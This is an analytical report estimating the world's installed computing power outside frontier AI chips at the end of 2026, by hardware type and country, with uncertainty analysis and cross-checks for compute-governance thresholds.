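A compromise estimate of 1.5 million cards a year from 2021 to 2026 leaves about 8 million in working order. The T4 reaches 65 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and the L4 reaches 121, so 80 TFLOP/s is a reasonable average, which gives a total of about 640 EFLOPS. This is by far the most uncertain number in this part of the count, and it could easily be as low as 250 EFLOPS or as high as 1,200. For training, these cards are much like gaming cards, with modest memory and slow links to one another, but they are already in data centres.

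### Google's and Huawei's chips

Google doesn't say how many TPUs it has made. Its TPUv3, from 2018, runs at 123 TFLOP/s, so if 200,000 of them still work, together they provide about 25 EFLOPS. The TPUv4 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,400, which is high enough to count as a frontier accelerator under Dean's test.

The newer TPUv5e, which Google designed to be small and cheap, has a TPP of only 3,152, so it falls below the threshold. CRN's *Google Was The Third Biggest Data Center Processor Supplier Last Year* reports that TechInsights counted 2 million TPUs shipped in 2023. If half were v4s and half v5es, which is a guess, the v4s provide about 275 EFLOPS and the v5es about 200.

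Huawei's first Ascend 910, from 2019, has a TPP of 4,096, which puts it just over the frontier line. Huawei can't have made many of them, because it lost access to the chip's manufacturer, TSMC, in September 2020. Even 300,000 would add less than 80 EFLOPS to the frontier total. The Ascend 310, a small 2018 chip for running trained models, reaches only 8 TFLOP/s.

Nvidia's H20 also fails the test. Epoch AI cites analysts' estimates that Nvidia shipped about a million in 2024, and reports another $4.6 billion of sales, or roughly 400,000 chips, in spring 2025. Together, these roughly 1.4 million chips provide about 210 EFLOPS.

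### What moving the line does

The table also gives these estimates in H100-equivalents, which count the V100 and the early TPUs at half their 16-bit weight.

| Chips | Working | 16-bit TFLOP/s each | Total, EFLOPS | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 150,000 | 125 | 19 | 10,000 |
| T4, A10, L4 and similar | 8 million | 80 | 640 | 650,000 |
| TPUv3 | 200,000 | 123 | 25 | 12,000 |
| TPUv5e | 1 million | 197 | 200 | 200,000 |
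| H20 | 1.4 million | 148 | 210 | 210,000 |
| **Below the threshold** | | | **1,100** | **1.1 million** |
| A100 | 1.3 million | 312 | 400 | 410,000 |
| TPUv4 | 1 million | 275 | 275 | 140,000 |
| **Including the A100 and TPUv4** | | | **1,800** | **1.6 million** |

An agreement that covers A100s would leave the first total uncovered, which could plausibly be from 650 to 1,700 EFLOPS. An agreement that exempts A100s would leave 1,500 EFLOPS uncovered, but the practical figure is nearer 1,800 because any threshold just above the A100 would also exempt the TPUv4.

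MIRI's draft treaty would cover much of this hardware because its threshold applies to clusters. Seventeen A100s with 80 GB of memory each exceed its memory limit. So do 81 T4s if the limit includes ordinary graphics memory; otherwise, a site would need 244 T4s to exceed the limit on processing power.

These chips matter more for training than their peak speed suggests. At the 40% utilisation assumed for accelerators, their 1,100 EFLOPS peak would become 440 EFLOPS sustained, not far below the 600 assumed for all the world's ordinary servers. The real figure is probably lower, because the V100 and T4 lack the BF16 format and most of the weaker cards have slow links.

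### What datasets that begin in 2022 leave out

Epoch AI's chip sales data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers, so they omit the V100, the early TPUs and about a third of all A100s. They also omit Nvidia's weaker cards from every year, because Epoch AI rounds sales of minor models down to zero.

The surviving hardware in these gaps totals about 800,000 H100e, with the weaker cards making up more than 80%. This total equals about 5% of the more than 15 million H100e that Epoch AI counts, but the gaps contain over 60% of the accelerator capacity below the threshold. Filtering the dataset for chips that fail Dean's test would therefore find the H20 and the TPUv5e but miss most of the rest.

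### The 500 listed supercomputers

The 500 machines on the November 2026 TOP500 list have a combined speed of 19.57 EFLOPS on HPL, the 64-bit Linpack benchmark. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) reports that 291 of them, or 58%, have accelerators. The ten fastest account for just over half the total, 9.86 EFLOPS, and the slowest reaches 0.0029 EFLOPS.

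HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision benchmark, is a better guide to what these machines could do in AI training. The table gives results in EFLOPS from TOP500's June list.

| Machine | Main chips | HPL | HPL-MxP | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, US | AMD MI300A | 1.74 | 16.7 | 9.6 |
| Aurora, US | Intel GPU Max | 1.01 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Frontier, US | AMD MI250X | 1.35 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| LineShine, China | LX2 processors | 2.20 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
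| JUPITER Booster, Germany | Nvidia GH200 | 1.00 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| CHIE-4, Japan | Nvidia B200 | 0.14 | 3.3 | 24.4 |
| Fugaku, Japan | A64FX processors | 0.44 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

The two machines without accelerators gain the least. CHIE-4, which SoftBank built from recent AI chips, gains the most. It ranks 21st on HPL but seventh on HPL-MxP.

The ten machines with the best HPL-MxP results total about 70 EFLOPS, 7.8 times their combined HPL speed. At that ratio, the whole list would reach about 150 EFLOPS. This is a high estimate because many of the smaller machines have no accelerators. Fewer than 400,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would sustain the same speed.

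### Counting each chip once

Adding the 500 listed machines to the world's stock of accelerators and servers would count most of their chips twice. Nvidia's revenue already includes the GPUs it sells to supercomputer centres, and server sales include machines built from Intel and AMD processors. In June, 107 listed systems used Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 62 used the A100's generation. Nvidia says its technology runs 81% of the list, but that share doesn't measure the overlap because it includes machines that use only Nvidia's networking equipment.

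The safest method is to count all commercial chips from sales figures and add only supercomputers with custom processors. LineShine is the largest of these, with a peak 16-bit speed of 11 EFLOPS, and Fugaku adds about 2. Including an allowance for unlisted Chinese machines, these supercomputers add about 25 EFLOPS in total.

AMD delivered the Frontier supercomputer's roughly 38,000 accelerators before Epoch AI's AMD data begin, so they are missing from the sales count. They are fast enough to belong with the frontier AI chips and would add about 14 EFLOPS to that category.

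LineShine counts as outside the frontier only because its chips are processors rather than accelerators. Dongarra lists the LX2's 16-bit speed as 241 TFLOP/s, which gives a TPP of 3,859, just under Dean's threshold. But he also lists 1,920 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each pair of chips, which would raise each chip's TPP to 7,680. A rule that covered all data-centre chips, not only accelerators, could well include the LX2.

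### Machines missing from the list

Owners enter the TOP500 voluntarily. Some run HPL to test a new machine and never submit the result (The Next Platform, 2025).

The best-known systems missing from the TOP500 list are China's. The country had 47 listed systems in June 2025 but only 18 in November 2026, against 163 for the United States, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Outside researchers have believed since 2021 that China has two other exascale machines, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3, which it never submitted. Common estimates put each at 1 to 2 EFLOPS at 64 bits, so together they would add 10% to 20% to the list's total. LineShine's debut makes these estimates more plausible, because that one machine accounted for almost 60% of the list's growth in the six months to June. These are scientific machines, though,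 and most of the 1,882 EFLOPS that China's industry ministry reported is in AI data centres.

There is no credible public total for classified systems, but a count based on chip sales already includes the Nvidia and AMD chips that intelligence agencies buy. It would miss only secret machines with custom chips. One as fast as El Capitan would add about 45 EFLOPS at 16 bits, which is small compared with the 1,100 EFLOPS of older and weaker accelerators.

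Corporate AI clusters are by far the largest gap in the TOP500. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, reports that only 27 systems were new in November, the fewest ever, and that the list's organisers see new hardware going into large AI clusters. Most companies don't submit their systems, though a few do, such as Microsoft, whose Eagle ranks seventh. JUPITER's 23,536 GPUs reach 1 EFLOPS on HPL, or about 42 TFLOP/s each. At that rate, xAI's Colossus 1, with 200,000 GPUs of the same generation, would reach 8.5 EFLOPS, nearly four times LineShine's score. The 4 million Hopper chips that Nvidia says it shipped outside China would reach about 170 EFLOPS, almost nine times the total for the whole list. All these chips are frontier accelerators that sales figures already count, so including them would add nothing to the total for hardware outside the frontier.

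## Adding it up and checking the total

The world's computing hardware outside frontier AI chips has a combined peak 16-bit speed of about 32,500 EFLOPS, or 3.25 × 10^22 FLOP/s, at the end of 2026. That equals about 33 million H100s, and the true figure is probably between 21 and 46 million. AI accelerators overtook this hardware in combined 16-bit speed during 2026, and their sales to date total roughly 53 million H100e.

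### The sum

Two corrections add about 400 EFLOPS to the subtotal for older accelerators, raising its central value from 1,100 to 1,500. Epoch AI's quarterly sales data list about 2.3 million TPUv5e chips sold by the end of 2024, more than twice the guess used earlier. They also list a million Trainium1 and Inferentia chips, which Amazon designed for its own data centres. The earlier count left these out, but they belong in it because their TPP of about 3,000 is below the frontier threshold.

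The central peak values, in EFLOPS, are then

3,000 (servers) + 19,000 (PCs and consoles) + 9,000 (phones and tablets) + 1,500 (older accelerators) + 25 (supercomputers with custom chips) ≈ 32,500

The sustained speeds use the earlier central values for utilisation: 20% for processors, 40% for accelerators, 50% for gaming cards and 12% for phones. Consoles have similar graphics hardware and cooling to gaming PCs, so 50% is reasonable for them too. Integrated graphics units share memory and cooling with the processor beside them, and 20% is a guess. For PCs and consoles, this gives

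(9,500 discrete GPUs + 2,900 consoles) × 0.5 + (6,000 integrated graphics + 800 processors) × 0.2 ≈ 7,600 EFLOPS

The table gives peak and sustained speeds in EFLOPS, except in the last row.

| Hardware | Peak, low | Peak, central | Peak, high | Sustained, low | Sustained, central | Sustained, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 1,800 | 3,000 | 4,900 | 280 | 600 | 1,300 |
| PCs and consoles | 12,000 | 19,000 | 27,000 | 4,200 | 7,600 | 14,000 |
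| Phones and tablets | 5,000 | 9,000 | 14,000 | 500 | 1,100 | 2,400 |
| Older accelerators | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,200 | 330 | 600 | 1,100 |
| Custom supercomputers | 15 | 25 | 70 | 3 | 5 | 14 |
| **Combined** | **21,000** | **32,500** | **45,000** | **5,800** | **9,900** | **17,000** |
| **Millions of H100s** | **21** | **33** | **46** | **15** | **25** | **43** |

The last row compares peak speeds with an H100's 16-bit peak, and sustained speeds with an H100 at 40% utilisation. The sustained ranges allow for errors in both peak speed and utilisation.

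PCs and consoles provide 58% of the peak total and 77% of the sustained total, because gaming cards lose relatively little speed in sustained use. The sustained figures are for devices that run all day and work separately. Training one large model across them would lose far more computing power, and phones and tablets would deliver only about 40 of their 1,100 EFLOPS.

### How uncertain the total is

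The low values for peak speed add up to 19,800 EFLOPS, and the high values add up to 48,200. Those sums exaggerate the uncertainty, because they require every subtotal to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Each subtotal then has a 5% chance of falling below its low value, and the chance that four independent subtotals all do so is 1 in 160,000.

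A better method treats each subtotal as lognormal, meaning that the true value is as likely to be 1.5 times the central estimate or more as it is to be two-thirds of it or less. This suits quantities that come from multiplying uncertain inputs, such as a number of devices and their average speed. The spread of each distribution is

σ = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29

where 3.29 is the number of standard deviations that a 90% range spans. For PCs and consoles, σ is ln(27,000 ÷ 12,000) ÷ 3.29, or 0.25. A typical error is therefore about 25%, or 4,600 EFLOPS. The typical errors are 2,800 EFLOPS for phones and tablets, 970 for servers and 370 for older accelerators. Independent errors partly cancel, so the typical error in the total is

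√(4,600² + 2,800² + 970² + 370²) ≈ 5,500 EFLOPS

With an error of 5,500, the total has a 90% chance of being between 24,000 and 42,000 EFLOPS. Simply adding the four errors would give 8,700 instead of 5,500.

But the errors aren't fully independent. If people keep their devices longer than assumed, the subtotals for PCs, consoles and phones are all too low. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of subtotals, which is a judgement call, widens the range to 21,000–45,000 EFLOPS. The table shows this range.

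The total depends most on two average speeds that nobody has measured well, those of integrated graphics in PCs and of typical phones. The range for integrated graphics, 3,000 to 10,000 EFLOPS, changes the total by −9% to +12%. The range for phones and tablets changes it by −12% to +15%, mostly because the speed of a typical phone is uncertain. The third important input is how long people keep their devices, which affects 86% of the total. The share of servers with matrix units matters a lot for the server subtotal but changes the world total by only about 3%.

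### The stock of AI accelerators

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales of AI accelerators at roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Because buyers need time to install chips, it estimates that about 16 million H100e were operating at that date if installation took one quarter, or 12 million if it took two.

Those are also the latest totals in Epoch AI's overviews. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, still gives its totals for late 2025. A figure for the end of 2026 therefore has to be a projection. The stock tripled in 2025, which means that buyers added about 13.3 million H100e that year. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, sales in 2026 are

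13.3 million × 2.5 ≈ 33 million H100e

Adding these to the 20 million gives about 53 million. Two findings in Epoch AI's *AI chips* are consistent with this estimate. 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would turn 20 million H100e into 52 million, and Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

If quarterly sales rose steadily through 2026, about 42 million H100e would be operating at the end of the year with a one-quarter delay between sale and operation, or 33 million with a two-quarter delay. The same calculation for the end of 2025 gives 15.5 and 11.9 million, close to Epoch AI's own figures.

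The projection is itself uncertain, because most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about 1.5-fold either side of the central estimate and the data still include retired chips. The total also includes weaker chips that belong outside the frontier, such as the H20 and the TPUv5e, but these make up less than 2% of it.

### Which is larger

The answer depends on the precision. The table compares peak speeds in EFLOPS, using all the accelerators sold by the end of 2026.

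| Precision | Hardware outside the frontier | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary cores | 14,500 | 3,600 |
| 16-bit | 32,500 | 53,000 |
| 8-bit floating point | 38,000 | 105,000 |

At 16 bits, accelerators have 1.6 times the computing power of the rest of the world's hardware, or about 1.3 times if only operating chips count. Accelerators are probably ahead, but their lead is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate for other hardware. A year earlier, other hardware was ahead because accelerator sales had reached only 20 million H100e.

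At 32 bits, ordinary hardware leads instead. It provides 630 EFLOPS from servers, 9,300 from PCs and consoles, 4,300 from phones and tablets, and about 300 from older accelerators. An H100's ordinary cores reach only 67 TFLOP/s, so 53 million H100e provide about 3,600 EFLOPS, about a quarter of that total. However, training on accelerators uses their matrix units, which reach 495 TFLOP/s on an H100 in the TF32 format. At that speed, the same stock would provide about 26,000 EFLOPS and lead again.

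At 8 bits, the accelerators' lead grows to almost threefold, because their speed doubles, while outside the frontier mainly the newest gaming cards have an 8-bit floating-point mode. Epoch AI's conversion also includes modes for 8-bit whole numbers, which many more gaming cards, laptops and servers have. Including those might raise the figure for ordinary hardware to around 65,000 EFLOPS, still well below the accelerators' 105,000.

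No AI company has access to more than a small part of either stock. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100e in December 2025. Hardware other than frontier AI chips has more than five times the peak speed of that total.

### Checking against spending

Multiplying yearly spending on hardware by the computing speed a dollar buys gives a rough check on the total. At average prices of about $800 for a PC, $400 for a phone, $350 for a tablet and $10,000 for a server, recent sales come to about $870 billion a year. Graphics cards and consoles bring this to about $900 billion a year, or $4.5 trillion over five years.

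An RTX 4090 cost $1,599 at launch and reaches 165 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, which is 103 GFLOP/s per dollar. If all the money had gone to cards like that, the world would have about 460,000 EFLOPS, 14 times the estimate. But most of it went to ordinary devices, which provide far less per dollar. For example, an $800 laptop with the Core i7-1185G7 reaches 4.1 TFLOP/s on its graphics unit, which is 5 GFLOP/s per dollar.

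About 5% of the spending goes on gaming cards, consoles and discrete laptop GPUs. Their value ranges from about 41 GFLOP/s per dollar, for a $500 PlayStation 5, to the RTX 4090's 103. If everything else gives as much per dollar as the laptop, the total is

low: $225 billion × 41 GFLOP/s + $4,275 billion × 5 GFLOP/s ≈ 31,000 EFLOPS

high: $225 billion × 103 GFLOP/s + $4,275 billion × 5 GFLOP/s ≈ 45,000 EFLOPS

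The estimate of 32,500 is near the bottom of this range, as it should be, because phones and servers provide somewhat less computing power per dollar than the laptop. The spending figure comes partly from the same sales counts as the estimate, so this check would reveal a large error in the average speeds but not an error in the number of devices sold.

Spending also helps explain how accelerators overtook everything else so quickly. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI, including buildings and power equipment, to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. If half of that buys chips, 33 million H100e cost about $15,000 each, or 66 GFLOP/s per dollar, which is 13 times what the laptop provides. Consumers and businesses still spend more on ordinary hardware than AI companies spend on chips, but they get much less computing power for it.

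### Checking against electricity

The electricity that computers use, multiplied by the operations they perform per joule, gives another estimate. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, applies this method to AI in data centres:

1. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts.
2. Dividing by 1.3 removes cooling and other building overheads.
3. Between 5% and 30% of the remaining power ran AI.
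4. AI hardware performs about 10^12 FLOP per joule.

The result is between 1.8 × 10^21 and 11 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Epoch AI's figures imply that buyers had about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024, or 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 16 bits, which is well within Sharma's range.

Sharma intends 10^12 FLOP per joule to allow for real-world losses, but it is closer to a peak figure for 2024 hardware. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so at its 16-bit peak it performs only 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. The rest of the server and the building roughly double the power draw. Sharma's result is therefore better read as peak throughput, which Epoch AI's count also measures.

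For personal devices, the electricity check disagrees sharply with the estimate. A PC uses perhaps 80 kilowatt-hours a year, a console 60, and a phone or tablet 5. Across all the world's devices, that comes to about 180 terawatt-hours, an average of 20 gigawatts. At full speed and power, an RTX 4090 performs 3.7 × 10^11 FLOP per joule and the laptop chip about 1.5 × 10^11. A middle value gives

20 × 10^9 W × 2.5 × 10^11 FLOP/J = 5 × 10^21 FLOP/s

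This is 5,000 EFLOPS, less than a fifth of the 28,000 EFLOPS in the table for PCs, consoles, phones and tablets.

The gap arises because electricity use depends on how much work the devices do, while installed capacity measures what they could do at full speed. Most personal devices spend most of the day switched off, asleep or nearly idle. Hilbert and López found the same pattern in the two decades to 2007.

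Running all these devices at full speed would take about 112 gigawatts, more than twice what the world's data centres drew in 2024. Accelerators need far less power for the same arithmetic. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that 15 million H100e need over 10 gigawatts. Personal devices would need about 60 gigawatts to match the 16-bit peak of those accelerators.

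### Checking against chip output

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Heim and Pilz that high-end data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of all chips made with advanced processes (7 nanometres or below) in 2022, and fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips made that year.

These shares count large and small chips equally. An H100 measures 814 square millimetres, roughly eight times the area of a phone processor. A better measure is the number of wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. According to Epoch AI's data, Nvidia sold about 770,000 A100s, A800s and H100s in 2022. About 60 such chips fit on a wafer. If a third of them were faulty, Nvidia needed only about 19,000 wafers.

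AI chips now use far more of the world's advanced silicon. Epoch AI estimates that factories made 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers at 3 to 5 nanometres for 2025's chips, and that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of them, or around 400,000. The rest went into products including smartphones, PCs and networking chips (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026).

This appears to contradict the estimate. Accelerator buyers got about 13.3 million H100e from those 400,000 wafers, or 33 per wafer. At that rate, the other 2.95 million wafers would have yielded 97 million H100e in a single year, three times the estimate for all the world's hardware outside the frontier.

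This is because chip designers use the silicon differently. At 16 bits, an H100 provides 1.2 TFLOP/s per square millimetre, an RTX 4090 provides 0.27 and the laptop chip provides about 0.03. Phone and laptop chips use most of their area for processor cores, memory, camera and video processing, and other functions.

These densities allow a better calculation. A wafer has an area of about 70,000 square millimetres. If three-quarters of that ends up in working chips, the 2.95 million wafers provide about 155 billion square millimetres. Discrete GPUs for gaming take up roughly 18 billion of this, at 73 million chips a year and an average of 250 square millimetres each. Treating the rest like the laptop chip gives

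18 billion × 0.27 TFLOP/s + 137 billion × 0.03 TFLOP/s ≈ 9,000 EFLOPS a year

If hardware lasts six years and sales grow 13% to 30% a year, the installed stock is 3.4 to 4.5 times the latest year's sales. That puts it between 31,000 and 41,000 EFLOPS, which agrees well with the estimate of 32,500.

The agreement is partly luck, because some large errors go in opposite directions. Treating networking chips like laptop chips makes the result too high, because they add almost nothing to the world's 16-bit capacity. Leaving out consoles and Intel's server processors makes it too low, because they mostly come from other production lines. The check would still catch an error of threefold or more.

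Epoch AI expects AI to take a growing share of advanced wafers as Nvidia's next generation moves to a 3-nanometre process. On these figures, a wafer used for accelerators yields about ten times as much 16-bit speed as one used for other chips. The computing power of accelerators could therefore keep growing faster than that of other chips even if total wafer production did not rise.

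## Which countries hold it

The United States and China together have nearly half of the world's computing hardware outside frontier AI chips, compared with about 82% of AI chips. National shares are rougher estimates than the world total because few governments count the computers on their territory. Researchers divide the total among countries using sales, customs records, surveys of users or official statistics, and each method can assign machines to the wrong country.

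### Sales by destination

Firms that estimate server sales usually also estimate where the buyers are. CAICT used such data to add up six years of server sales, and estimated that China had 33% of the world's computing capacity in 2021 and 31% in 2023, when the United States had 41%, Europe 15% and Japan 4%. CAICT also breaks down the 2023 shares by type of machine.

| Type of machine | United States | China |
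|---|---|---|
| General servers | 36% | 28% |
| AI servers | 43% | 33% |
| Supercomputers | 54% | 20% |

A single year's sales can be misleading. Chinese buyers took about 4.2 million servers in 2023, or 35% of the 12 million sold worldwide, but world sales fell 21% that year while China's sales of general servers rose 1%. Adding up six years of sales smooths out such swings but doesn't correct for resale across borders.

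The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024), which counts servers rather than computing capacity, puts 60% of the world's installed servers in Europe and North America, which have 17% of the world's people. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that the United States has 30.9 million servers. That is about 40% of the world's stock, which leaves about 20% for Europe and Canada.

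These shares don't fit well with China's official count of over 25 million servers, which would be about a third of the world's. Europe, North America and China would then have 93%, leaving only 7% for Japan, India, South Korea, Brazil and everywhere else, so at least one of the shares must be too high. CAICT's 28% is a safer figure for China than a third because it is based on the same kind of sales data for China and the world.

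### Customs records

Customs records cover almost every country, but they sort goods into broad categories. According to World Trade Atlas, an online guide to trade data, the trade codes can't separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs. The records also miss goods that a country makes and sells at home, which leaves a serious gap in the data on China.

Re-exports cause further errors. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* ranks Hong Kong as the largest importer of processor chips in 2023, because traders ship chips through it to buyers elsewhere. A chip that enters China may also leave inside a laptop.

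Smuggling can make two countries' records of the same trade differ. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Some exporters also lie about what they ship. Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers that an exporter had declared as electric components. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister told parliament the authorities lacked proper records of chip customers.

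According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Advanced AI chips are easier to trace than most goods because nearly all of them pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, released in October 2026, uses this fact and combines customs records with estimates of domestic production.

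The US share is still rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the US accounted for 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but a smaller share of their computing power, so its average chip is a little over half as powerful as the world average. Export controls and a reliance on weaker chip models account for the difference.

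CAICT's 33% for AI servers in 2023 and Epoch AI's 10% could both be right, because they cover different periods. CAICT's figure includes sales from 2018 onwards, and the US did not restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China until October 2022. Most of the AI computing power that Epoch AI counts dates from after CAICT's figure.

Counting known data centres gives China an even smaller share. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres, built or under construction, are in China. However, these 60 or so sites represent only about 27% of the world's AI computing power, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats similar data on Chinese sites as a lower bound. Counts of buildings are even less useful because they ignore size. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* reports that the United States has 5,427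 data centres, or 45% of the world's total, which is far below its share of AI computing power.

### User surveys

Surveys are most useful for personal devices. CNNIC's *第 56 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2025) is part of a series of surveys of Chinese internet use that began in 1997. 高 (2026) reports in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* that China had 1.125 billion internet users at the end of 2025. If each user has about one smartphone, China has roughly 22% of the world's five billion smartphones. The 289 million phones that CAICT reports for China in 2023 were about a quarter of world sales, which suggests a slightly higher share.

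These surveys count people, so they miss second devices and give a cheap phone the same weight as an expensive one. India has about 700 million smartphones, or 14% of the world's, but most of them are cheap. Assuming 40 million iPhones at the world average speed for iPhones, and 0.7 TFLOP/s for each of the others, their combined 16-bit speed is

40 million × 2.8 TFLOP/s + 660 million × 0.7 TFLOP/s ≈ 570 EFLOPS

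That is only 7% of the total for the world's phones.

### Official statistics and the TOP500

Governments can count machines that market researchers never see, but they also decide what to include and publish. The TOP500 list of supercomputers has a similar weakness because entry is voluntary.

In November 2026, the United States had 33% of the listed machines and China 3.6%. China had about 13% of their combined speed, nearly all of it from LineShine. Adding the two exascale machines that outside researchers believe China kept off the list would raise that share to between 21% and 28%. The Tony Blair Institute warned in 2024 that such omissions would make the balance of computing power harder to verify.

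### China's official figures

The Chinese government's published totals for the country's computing power are not a single series, because both the scope and the precision changed. China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) gives 280 EFLOPS for the end of 2024, and later announcements give 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 and 1,590 for the end of 2025. The almost sixfold increase in a year is therefore not a reliable measure of growth.

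| Date | EFLOPS | Scope | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 230 | All computing facilities | 32-bit |
| End of 2024 | 280 | All computing facilities | Probably 32-bit |
| End of 2024 | 90 | The AI part of the 280 | Probably 32-bit |
| June 2025 | 788 | AI only | 16-bit, by inference |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | AI only | 16-bit |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | AI only | 16-bit |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | AI only | Probably 16-bit |

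The 280 EFLOPS includes ordinary servers, while the later figures cover only AI hardware. Starting from the 90 EFLOPS of AI capacity fixes this mismatch, but the ministry also probably switched from measuring speed at 32-bit precision to 16-bit precision. People's Daily's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) treats the change from 90 to 788 EFLOPS as real growth, yet forecasts growth of just over 40% for the whole of 2025.

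The June 2025 figure of 788 must also be at 16 bits. Xinhua reports that the 16-bit total for June 2026, 2,185, was up 177% on the year, and dividing it by 2.77 gives 789.

An outside estimate for 2024 also suggests that the official figure of 90 EFLOPS is measured on a different basis. IDC and the server maker Inspur estimated China's AI capacity that year at 725 EFLOPS, eight times the official figure, according to 谷, a Chinese reporter. A difference in numerical precision alone could explain a gap that large. An A100 is 16 times as fast at 16 bits as it is on its ordinary 32-bit cores, a V100 is 8 times as fast and an H20 is 3.4 times as fast.

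The non-AI part of the 2024 total supports this explanation. Subtracting the 90 EFLOPS of AI computing from the total of 280 leaves 190. CAICT's sales-based figures for China's general servers and supercomputers, extended by a year at their recent growth rates, come to about 170. These results are close, so the two sources differ mainly on AI hardware. The ministry probably rated AI chips by the speed of their ordinary cores, not their matrix units.

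Even the 16-bit figures may not all cover the same facilities. Growth of 146% in the year to September 2026 implies a capacity of about 1,050 EFLOPS in September 2025. That would mean capacity grew 51% in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 16% to 19% in each of the next three quarters. Chinese companies may have installed unusually many chips in late 2025, but the National Data Administration published the year-end figure and may have counted facilities that the industry ministry left out.

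Provincial totals have the same problem. The Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) gives the province 65.5 EFLOPS of AI capacity at the end of 2025. That is only 4% of the national 16-bit figure, which is surprisingly low for a province that ranks second on a national index of computing power, so Jiangsu may still be reporting capacity at 32-bit speeds.

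The official national 16-bit figure of 1,590 EFLOPS equals about 1.6 million H100s. This agrees fairly well with Epoch AI's estimates, which imply that China had about 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. The agreement suggests that the government isn't using the doubled speeds that manufacturers advertise for sparse matrices. If it were, the official figure would equal only 800,000 H100s, fewer than Epoch AI thinks China obtained without smuggling.

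### Location, ownership and use

A server can be in one country, belong to a company from another and do work for customers in a third. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) find a similar split across the wider AI supply chain. Swiss companies have a role in nine parts of the chain, but only one part has activity on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies have a role in one part, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. They caution that neither a company's nationality nor its location is enough to show that a government controls it.

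Counting AI chips by owner happens to give the United States about the same share as counting them by location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and its import data place 72% in the United States. The two groups of chips overlap but aren't the same, because these companies have data centres abroad and other owners have chips in the United States. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier AI developers don't own the chips they use, so ownership is also a poor guide to who uses them.

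Renting across borders matters most for China. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates leave out chips abroad that Chinese customers rent through the cloud, which US rules generally allow. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

Megaspeed, a company nominally based in Singapore, shows how the three counts can differ. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into Southeast Asia from 2022 to 2025, according to C4ADS, and Grunewald reports that it rented servers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Those servers count toward Southeast Asia by location, Singapore by ownership and China by use. If smugglers later moved some of them into China, as US investigators suspect, those servers should count toward China by location as well.

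Computing power is best counted by location when estimating what a government could take over, because its police can reach a data centre on its own territory but not one abroad. Counting by the owner's country instead would hardly change the figures for PCs, consoles, phones and tablets, which make up 86% of the world total outside frontier AI chips, because people nearly always use these devices in the country where they live.

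### Estimates by country

The table divides the world total of 32,500 EFLOPS by location. All figures are peak 16-bit speeds at the end of 2026, and Turkey serves as an example of a mid-sized state.

| | Servers | PCs and consoles | Phones and tablets | Older accelerators | Total | World share | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,100 | 5,500 | 900 | 800 | 8,300 | 26% | Medium |
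| China | 840 | 3,600 | 2,200 | 350 | 7,000 | 22% | Medium |
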